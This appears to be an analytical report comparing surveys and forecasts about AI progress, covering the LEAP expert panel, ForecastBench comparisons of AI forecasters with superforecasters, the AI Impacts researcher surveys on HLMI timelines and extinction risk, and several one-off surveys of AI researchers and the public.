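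| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents correctly expected large gains on all five benchmarks, but their FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

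Epoch AI was puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified did not get closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems were the cause because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%, but a later audit by OpenAI makes that explanation more likely. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who had not seen the expected answers might have scored only about 84%, less than the forecast of 88%.

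The largest miss was on revenue, which forecasters underestimated. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to the correct total gives about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline could explain roughly 40% of the shortfall. Revenue also grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year, faster than almost anyone expected.

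Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of about 81% of these ranges contained it, compared with only 58% for revenue. Respondents were both further off and too confident in their revenue forecasts.

Respondents had mixed results predicting whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both ratings rose. The median was 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that rating rose too. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

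Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third out of more than 400 participants, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that this contradicts the common view that people overestimate AI's practical effects.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* tentatively suggests that, on a naive reading, AI is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, because respondents got the benchmark results about right. The survey's data weaken that reading, since respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). People who agree on next year's scores can also disagree by decades about HLMI if they disagree about how much of what matters the tests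 capture. The definition of HLMI is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project describes it as outperforming people at every cognitive task, while the definition Epoch quotes covers every task, which would seem to include physical work.

The second round closed on 25 January 2026. It covered benchmarks, revenue and public opinion again, as well as how much AI speeds up people's work.

### When AI would match superforecasters

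In LEAP's fifth wave, panelists predicted when an AI would first beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public.

When the institute published these results on 23 February 2026, its summary called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the summary left out doubts found in the full report. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024. Many questions concerned weather, sport or financial data, which a machine can look up quickly. New AI systems entered every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck. Several superforecasters who gave an early date had therefore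 added that the achievement would mean little.

The company's complaint about the summary is fair, although the company has a commercial interest in the answer. The institute correctly reported that the forecast was early, but a reader of the summary could easily mistake a prediction about one test for a prediction that AI would replace human forecasters.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were modestly ahead of the best model. They quoted a podcast in which Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to catch up and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute sided with Cowen. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically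 indistinguishable from superforecasters.

The p-value for Cassi's system, the best of them, was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal accuracy but does not prove it. The institute also warns that its comparison with a 2024 baseline becomes less reliable every month.

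Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss forecasts in teams. It also questioned the "market questions" on which Cassi's system had ranked above the superforecasters. ForecastBench takes these questions from prediction sites and shows AI systems the current market price, so a system could score well by copying it. An earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with that price.

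In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether forecasters on ForecastBench beat the market price they had seen, using results up to 11 August. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 would seem to beat it by luck alone. The superforecasters came close but did not clearly beat the price either. The market questions reveal little about which group has better judgement, since neither has shown that it adds much to the price.

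Contests with fresh human forecasts give better evidence, and they also suggest that bots and people forecast about equally well. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits a team of professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots' average deficit fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer deficit could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September 2026 an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

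LEAP's question may still be open, because it requires AI to beat superforecasters, not just match them. When the economist Tim Harford wrote about ForecastBench in autumn 2026 (*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*), superforecasters had 68.9 points and the best specialised AI had 68.8. He was impressed by how close the scores were but stressed the long list of caveats. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which will provide a more current human score for comparison. Even so, with a gap of only 0.1 points, a forecast of 2030 looks late and one of 2033 very late.

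### Forecasts made by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute now uses AI forecasts itself. Its September 2026 dashboard takes the median answer from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro and two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their median forecast was an 8.5% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050, about twice the median estimate from LEAP's experts. The institute argues that results on ForecastBench give some reason to trust such forecasts.

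That is a weak basis for trusting forecasts about 2050. The ForecastBench questions resolved so far were mostly short-term, and in the 2022 tournament short-run accuracy was not clearly related to views on long-run risk. AI forecasters may also misjudge AI in the same way people do, as the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten, telling a model to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress doesn't help, because the model raises all its AI forecasts without working out what those views imply.

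The dashboard includes one forecast that can soon be checked. The models predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would reach 176 by 10 March 2027. The top score was 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), and had been rising by about 14 points a year. The forecast therefore implies a gain of about nine points in six months, compared with seven if the trend continues. If the models underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters have, the true figure will be above 176.

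### From test scores to social effects

LEAP's experts have set their benchmark forecasts too low, but the scored forecasts only partly support the conclusion that their forecasts for jobs, growth and risk are also too low. In the 2025 survey, people who predicted test scores well erred in opposite directions on revenue and public concern. The experts' benchmark errors therefore do not show which way their social forecasts will err.

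In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds a similar pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is now at the AI Futures Project. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but its political and cultural predictions mostly did not. Nardo argues that extending a trend line works for computing power and test scores but often fails for politics, which increasingly shapes what happens with AI.

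Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on a codebase with millions of lines. LEAP's panelists mostly based their forecasts of modest social change on obstacles such as regulation and slow-moving companies, which higher benchmark scores don't remove.

The economics study gives a rough idea of how much a correction would matter. Suppose the benchmark misses led its experts to raise their chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 from about 15% to 60%. They expect rapid progress to add roughly 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth around 2050, so their growth forecast would rise by 0.45 × 1.5, or about 0.7 points a year. Over twenty years, that would make the economy about 15% larger, a substantial gain but far short of the explosive growth some writers expect. A bigger revision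 would need evidence that the experts had also underestimated how much a given level of AI affects the economy. The 2025 revenue figures are a first hint of that, although they measure what customers paid three companies, not how much more those customers produced.

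## The latest AI Impacts survey and how it compares with the panel

AI Impacts' latest survey gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, while LEAP's median expert gives 2050 for the similar-sounding artificial general intelligence (AGI). The two projects described different milestones to different people about sixteen months apart and combined the answers differently, so the eight-year gap doesn't show that LEAP's experts are more sceptical than the conference authors surveyed by AI Impacts.

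### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in the series in December 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026. The results below come from press coverage, mainly by Portfolio.

The team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, the same six venues it had used in the previous round. It received 2,052 replies, or 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 round had more respondents, 2,778, although AI Impacts describes this survey on its website as the largest of AI researchers at the time.

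The response rate has fallen in each of the last two surveys, from 17% in 2022. The rate among genuine authors depends on how many addresses on the list were wrong. If the only wrong addresses were those of the 472 people the team removed, the rate was about 8%. If wrong addresses were as common among people who never replied as among those who did, it was still only 10%.

A low response rate is normal for a survey sent to so many people. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, wrote an *FAQ* on the survey's methods in October 2025. It cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26%. The analysis predicted a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

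The people who reply could still hold unusual opinions. To limit this, the team pays respondents, sends many reminders and doesn't mention risk in the invitation. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines put the median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, the same as respondents overall, so that figure did not come from people with a special interest in AI risk. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected HLMI earlier, so a balanced sample might have given an earlier date.

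In 2024 the team also asked people who declined to take the survey why they had declined. Only twelve answered, and two of them gave reasons that included not wanting to encourage a slowdown in AI or draw attention away from present-day problems. Twelve answers are too few to show how common such refusals are.

The leading AI companies publish less and less at these six venues, so the team thinks their researchers are probably under-represented. More reminders would not reach those who are missing from the list. LEAP also has too few researchers from these companies, but it corrects for this with weights.

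The questions have barely changed since 2016. The team has added a few and edited some outdated task descriptions. It tests the wording by asking volunteers to think aloud as they take the survey.

### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

The table shows the 50% years for HLMI, which concerns tasks, and for "full automation of labor", which concerns occupations.

| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
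|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round, a difference too small to matter here.

The forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024, a smaller shift than the previous one. Portfolio points out that HLMI was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 18 years away in the latest one. Of that 27-year difference, eight years come from the time that passed between the surveys and 19 from a change in the forecast.

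The latest shift probably reflects a real change of opinion, although the evidence is weaker than for the thirteen-year shift. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates, but their share of the sample would have had to rise by about 45 percentage points to produce a five-year shift on its own, which is very unlikely. The lower response rate may still have changed the sample in other ways. The forecast for full automation also moved 18 years earlier, which makes a chance result less likely.

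The two dates in each round are inconsistent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but the 2024 respondents put it 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the survey team still does not know why, though it thinks the definitions and the way it asks the questions play a part. One possibility is that respondents picture a particular nurse or judge when asked about "every occupation" but think about "every task" only in the abstract.

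The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation has nearly halved since 2022, but respondents have not become more consistent. In the 2022 round, they put HLMI 38 years away and full automation 142 years away. In 2024, the figures were 18 and 74 years. In all three rounds, they put full automation about four times as far away as HLMI, so the gap has shrunk only because both dates have come closer.

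The survey also covers narrower milestones. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Portfolio's account of the 2024 round gives no dates for milestones like these.

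### Extinction, everyday harms and the pace of research

Respondents' median answer on the chance of human extinction or a similar loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in this round. The survey has three versions of this question and gives each respondent one at random. The first covers future advances in AI in general, the second covers only disasters that happen because people cannot control AI, and the third covers only the next 100 years.

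Across all three versions, 1,489 people answered in 2024, and their average answer was 18.2%. About 51% put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

The median doubled, but this is weaker evidence of growing concern than it seems. Because 51% of respondents answered 10% or higher, the combined median would have fallen below 10% if about fifteen of them had answered 5% instead of 10%. One of the versions already had a median of 10% in 2023. Concern may well have grown, but the median tends to jump between round numbers, which exaggerates small changes.

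In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents put the chance of disaster at 1% or less, and he concludes that experts in the field cannot agree on anything. His conclusion goes a little too far, because at least three-quarters of respondents put the chance at 1% or more, which most people would consider alarming for a disaster of this size.

People may also find it hard to express very small probabilities. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, described in the FAQ, some participants saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of participants who answered in the usual way.

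Grace replies that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% would probably type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that respondents who have thought most about the subject give similar or slightly higher answers. This is a good argument against treating the 5% and 10% answers as badly rounded tiny numbers, but it doesn't show that the same people would give those answers if the question came with examples.

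The result is also hard to compare with LEAP's 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. LEAP's definition of a catastrophe requires mass deaths, while the AI Impacts question includes a permanent loss of human power even if nobody dies. Two of the question's three versions also have no deadline. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction.

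More respondents were worried about nearer problems. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% considered it a substantial or extreme concern that AI would make false information such as deepfakes easier to spread, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were this concerned about authoritarian control, inequality and dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These figures don't measure how likely or severe respondents thought each problem was. Someone could worry more about deepfakes because they already exist and still believe that an AI with the wrong goals could do far more damage.

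When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed more on safety research, with 72% wanting more or much more of it.

### Twenty-one months from answers to results

Grace and colleagues surveyed their 2023 respondents in October and released the results less than three months later, on 5 January 2024. The results of the December 2024 survey took 21 months to come out. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked for newer surveys in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that hers should be out soon. Three months later, her FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon". In the FAQ, she also argued against waiting for journals to publish AI surveys,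 because the results are "much more interesting sooner than later".

In autumn 2026, the finding that AI researchers expect HLMI by 2042 predates a year and a half of rapid progress, and it comes from people who qualified for the survey by publishing in 2023. Portfolio draws the more careful conclusion from the results that many researchers were already worried long before the public warnings of September 2026.

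The delay does not affect comparisons with earlier rounds, which depend only on when people answered. It is mainly a problem for people who want to know what researchers think now. LEAP is much more timely, since the results of its first three waves came out within months.

### LEAP's question about AGI

In LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked them to assume that this happens and forecast the year. To count as AGI, a commercially available AI system has to meet two conditions:

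- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, in every sector, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Human performance is measured by 2025 standards, so workers who later become more productive do not raise the threshold. An AI lawyer would have to outperform roughly nine out of ten lawyers of 2025 on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. A system that was an excellent lawyer, programmer and accountant but a mediocre diplomat would not qualify, because the definition covers every such occupation.

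The cost condition is much looser. If an accountant costs an employer $60 an hour, the AI can cost up to $300 for the same work and still meet the condition. Few employers would replace an accountant at that price, so AGI could exist under this definition for some time before it had much effect on employment.

A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than outperforming someone at the 90th percentile. Panelists probably used the longer definition, since the institute gives it when it states the full question.

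The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

Panelists were forecasting when a majority would vote that the technology qualifies, which could be later than when it arrives. Someone who expects the technology in 2045, and thinks her colleagues will take five years to accept that it qualifies, should answer 2050. Unlike the first-wave question on rapid progress, this question is about the probability of an event, the majority vote.

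The vote may be difficult to hold, because a member who was 50 in 2025 will be 75 in 2050. The outcome will depend on who is on the panel by then, if it still exists.

### Converting LEAP's dates

The years 2039, 2050 and 2065 all assume that AGI arrives this century. To remove the assumption, multiply each probability by 80%:

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
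| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so if the conditional chance rises steadily between those years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

This date is only an illustration, because the 80% and the conditional years are medians of separate answers. Here are three invented experts whose medians match LEAP's:

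| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Hugo | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Ines | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall chances is 30%. The institute has each panelist's answers to both questions, so it could calculate each person's overall chance and publish the median.

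### Why 2042 and 2050 cannot be compared

The table lists the main differences between the two questions and the likely effect of each on LEAP's date relative to AI Impacts'.

| | AI Impacts: HLMI | LEAP: AGI | Likely effect on LEAP's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | 90% of non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations | Earlier |
| Cost | Less than human workers | Up to five times human labour | Earlier |
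| Quality | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th percentile | Unclear |
| Availability | Machines can do the work | The system is on the market | Later |
| Who judges | No one in particular | A majority of the panel | Probably later |
| Assumption | Science continues without major disruption | A majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | Unclear |
| Date of answers | December 2024 | April to May 2026 | Earlier, if forecasts kept getting shorter |
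| Respondents | Authors at six venues | Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers | Unclear |

The AI Impacts respondents gave their date on the assumption that no war, ban or other event would interrupt research. LEAP's panelists had to allow for such events in their 80%, but when giving their date they could ignore any that would delay AGI beyond 2100.

LEAP's date is eight years later than 2042, or about fifteen years later if one uses the converted date of 2057, even though two facts suggest it should be earlier. First, LEAP's milestone is clearly easier in the work it covers and the cost it allows. An AI that handles office work well at five times the human price would satisfy those parts of LEAP's definition and still be far from HLMI. Second, LEAP's members answered later, after AI Impacts' respondents had repeatedly brought their dates forward.

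This may mean that LEAP's members expect slower progress than the conference authors, but the effect of wording in the AI Impacts survey is large enough to account for the whole gap. In that survey, the same kind of respondents, in the same month, gave 2042 when asked about tasks and 2098 when asked about occupations. LEAP's definition mentions both, since it covers 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the word "occupation" leads people to give later dates, LEAP's members could give a later date than the conference authors while holding the same views.

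The Forecasting Research Institute could test whether the wording of the milestone explains its LEAP panel's later date by giving AI Impacts' HLMI question to a random half of the panel and its own AGI question to the other half. A difference between the halves would show the effect of the questions. If LEAP's members still gave a later date for HLMI than the conference authors did, the wording could not be the reason.

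### Average curves and median answers

The projects also combine answers differently. AI Impacts averages the curves it fits to its respondents' answers, while LEAP reports the median answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement. Many different curves pass close to the same three points, and there is more than one reasonable way to combine them.

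Suppose three researchers give the following chances that a milestone will arrive:

| Researcher | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 70% | 95% | 98% | 2028 |
| Emil | 10% | 25% | 50% | 2050 |
| Farah | 10% | 30% | 45% | 2060 |
| Average of the curves | 30% | 50% | 64% | 2040 |

AI Impacts' method gives 2040, while the median of the three researchers' own 50% years is 2050, which is Emil's answer. AI Impacts' date is earlier because Dana's near-certainty raises the average probability, whereas the median depends only on her date being earlier than Emil's. If her 50% year were 2049, the median would still be 2050.

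Averaging can also give the later date. Suppose Dana gives a 50% chance by 2045, 60% by 2050 and 75% by 2080; Emil gives 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2080; and Farah gives 0% for both 2050 and 2080. The median 50% year is still 2050, but the average chance is only 37% by 2050 and doesn't reach 50% until 2080. Readers therefore can't tell from the published dates alone whether AI Impacts' 2042 would be earlier or later if the team used medians.

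AI Impacts' fitted curves also assume that HLMI will eventually arrive, even for a respondent who doubts that it ever will, because the probabilities across all years must add up to 100%. LEAP includes a direct question about this doubt, at least for the period before 2100, and its median expert gives a 20% chance that the panel will not recognise AGI by then.

The choice of headline figure also matters. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 in the 2023 round. The forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* discusses Adamczewski's reanalysis, and an automatic summary beneath the post puts the median expert's chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The two results describe different milestones, so the method explains only part of the difference. Still, the 55-year range shows researchers' uncertainty much better than a single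 year does.

### Sample size, trends and reasons

AI Impacts' most obvious advantage is its larger sample. If half of researchers held an opinion, an estimate from a random sample of 1,580 would be within about 2.5 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. With the 231 experts who answered LEAP's economics survey in early 2026, the margin would be about 6.4 points.

The advantage is smaller for many individual questions. In 2023, AI Impacts put most questions to only 5–50% of its respondents so that it could fit more into a short survey. The same shares of the 2024 sample would be 79 to 790 people, with margins of error of about 11 and 3.5 percentage points. LEAP puts a typical question to its whole panel, so it can measure some opinions as precisely as AI Impacts does, even though AI Impacts' full sample is several times larger. Neither margin accounts for differences between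 people who reply and people who don't.

The AI Impacts survey's population is also more clearly defined. Anyone can look up who published at NeurIPS in 2023, and another team could repeat the survey using the same rules. LEAP's population depends more on its designers' choices. AI Impacts has the better sample for learning what people who publish AI research believe, but LEAP is more useful for readers who also want the views of economists and policy researchers.

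The AI Impacts series goes back to 2016, a longer record than any panel has yet. LEAP has asked its AGI question only once, so it cannot yet show whether its members' predicted dates are changing.

LEAP's scoring advantage applies mainly to its short-run questions. A forecast of next year's benchmark score can soon be checked, but no one can score the AGI forecast until a majority of the panel agrees that AGI has arrived or the century ends. For AGI, LEAP's clear definition is useful mainly because readers can see what the experts had in mind.

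The written reasons may be more valuable. They have already shown that LEAP's panelists read some questions differently. AI Impacts asks only a random subset of respondents to explain some of their answers in their own words. A few hundred written explanations from each group might show why the same population expects machines to be able to do every task decades before they can do every occupation, which is still unclear after four rounds of the survey.

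## One-off surveys of AI researchers and other experts

In most surveys of AI experts since 2024, participants have answered only once, mainly about their opinions. The largest used answers from 4,260 researchers, about 18 times as many experts as answered LEAP's economics survey in early 2026. Recruiting thousands of people is much easier for one short questionnaire than for three years of monthly ones. One-off surveys can also cover what researchers value, fear or want to fund, which later events cannot prove right or wrong.

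### Who answered

A team at University College London ran the 4,260-person survey and reported it in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team started from 43,325 AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website for papers that have not yet passed peer review. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team randomly chose 99,516 of them. The team offered no payment and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

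The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share of invited authors who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. They worked in 92 countries, and 77% had jobs in universities or research organisations. They were a broader group than the conference authors AI Impacts surveys, because the papers also came from scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

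*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed researchers who had published in the same six venues that AI Impacts uses. Invitations reached 9,407 randomly chosen authors in May 2024, and 582 (6.2%) answered at least the first question, in return for $50. The emails said only that the survey was about AI, so people with a special interest in machine consciousness had no particular reason to join. The team also asked 825 US adults the same questions.

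Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared experts with the public in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). McClain and colleagues surveyed 5,410 US adults from 12 to 18 August 2024. They also surveyed 1,013 experts living in the US who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, according to the news report *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds*. Pew weighted the public's answers but not the experts', because nobody knows the makeup of the population of all AI experts. LEAP's designers avoided this problem by treating their own list of experts as the population.

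The smallest of the four surveys, of 475 researchers, was part of a larger project by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. From summer 2024 to spring 2025, 24 experienced researchers convened by the society's president wrote about 17 topics in AI research, drawing on the survey. AIhub, a news site about AI research, describes the survey as community feedback. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 53% were in North America.

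### Hopes, worries and priorities

The experts Pew surveyed were much more optimistic about AI than the public. According to the regional news report *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of US adults. Among the adults, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts.

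The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members a similar question in spring 2026. Among the experts, 57.5% expected a positive effect, almost the same share as in Pew's survey. Among LEAP's public members, 42% did, about two and a half times Pew's figure for the public. Public opinion may have changed in the twenty months between the surveys, and the answer options may have differed. Recruitment could also explain part of the difference between the two public results. Pew finds its public respondents by randomly sampling home addresses, while most of LEAP's had already taken part in the institute's earlier studies. If those volunteers are unusually keen on AI, LEAP understates the gap between experts and the general public.

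O'Donovan and colleagues found a smaller gap between researchers and the public on how companies should obtain training data. A quarter of their respondents thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 37% of the UK public in an earlier poll. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share favoring explicit permission was about 49% in both groups.

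In the same survey, 54% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% thought the risks were greater, according to Tech Brew (2025). Researchers could have given the middle answer because they think AI will change little or because they expect both great benefits and great harm. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard that separated these views. About 41% of those scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

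In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned if private companies develop it. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist.

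Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the public about AI systems with subjective experience, which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. Among researchers, 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems and 59% disagreed. Among the public, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed. Researchers were almost evenly split on whether governments should regulate such systems now, while 66% of the public wanted regulation now.

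The median researcher in the survey gave a 1% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Other researchers gave the year by which the chance would reach a set level, and their median year for 90% was also 2100. They could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. These forecasts may never be scored, because scientists have no agreed test for subjective experience. The median researcher gave only a 60% chance that people would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience.

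### Why only 3% named existential risk

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. The team presents this result as a corrective to the attention that the media and policymakers give such risks.

The figure depends heavily on how the team asked the question and sorted the answers. The 3,718 respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted each reply into up to three of 51 categories. The most common category, malicious use, covered only 10.6% of replies. Existential risk covered 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0%, advanced AI 2.0%, unspecified safety fears 1.6% and human disempowerment 1.0%. These five would add up to 12% if no reply fell into more than one of them, so fears about advanced AI remain a minority concern however one groups the answers. Combining other categories also raises their totals.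 Nearly a quarter of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

People can also think a disaster fairly likely without naming it as their main worry. Someone who gives human extinction a 10% chance may worry more about disinformation because it is already happening. When AI Impacts asked about concerns one at a time in December 2024, 46% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Both results can be accurate, because respondents could report serious concern about something that wasn't their main worry.

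O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking for probabilities, which they say masks the uncertainty and diversity among researchers. The criticism seems only partly fair. In AI Impacts' latest survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 1% or less, and another quarter at 25% or more, so the diversity is easy to see. But someone who thinks the question is misguided cannot express that with a percentage.

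The survey's size helps when comparing groups. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% compared with 4%). With roughly 670 women and 3,000 men answering, that difference is more than three times its standard error. In a sample of 231 with the same mix, it would be less than one standard error and could easily be chance. A large sample does not correct for nonresponse, however.

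### "AGI is inevitable"

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". They did not define AGI or give a date. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither.

Here are four invented researchers who might have answered:

- Jonas expects machines to outperform people at almost all work by 2035. He agrees.
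- Keiko expects the same, but not before 2300. She agrees.
- Liam thinks companies could build such machines by 2035 but that governments could still prevent it. He disagrees.
- Mona thinks today's chatbots already count as AGI. She agrees.

Jonas and Keiko give the same answer although they predict dates centuries apart. Jonas and Liam expect similar things of the technology but give opposite answers, because Liam thinks people still have a choice. Readers cannot tell from the 51% agreement figure how many respondents resemble each of these people. Respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed might think AGI is as likely as not, or that the term is meaningless.

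News coverage can hide this ambiguity. Tech Brew defined AGI as a system that performs at least as well as humans at most tasks. The survey's respondents had not seen that definition, but Tech Brew's readers could easily have assumed that 51% of researchers thought such a system inevitable.

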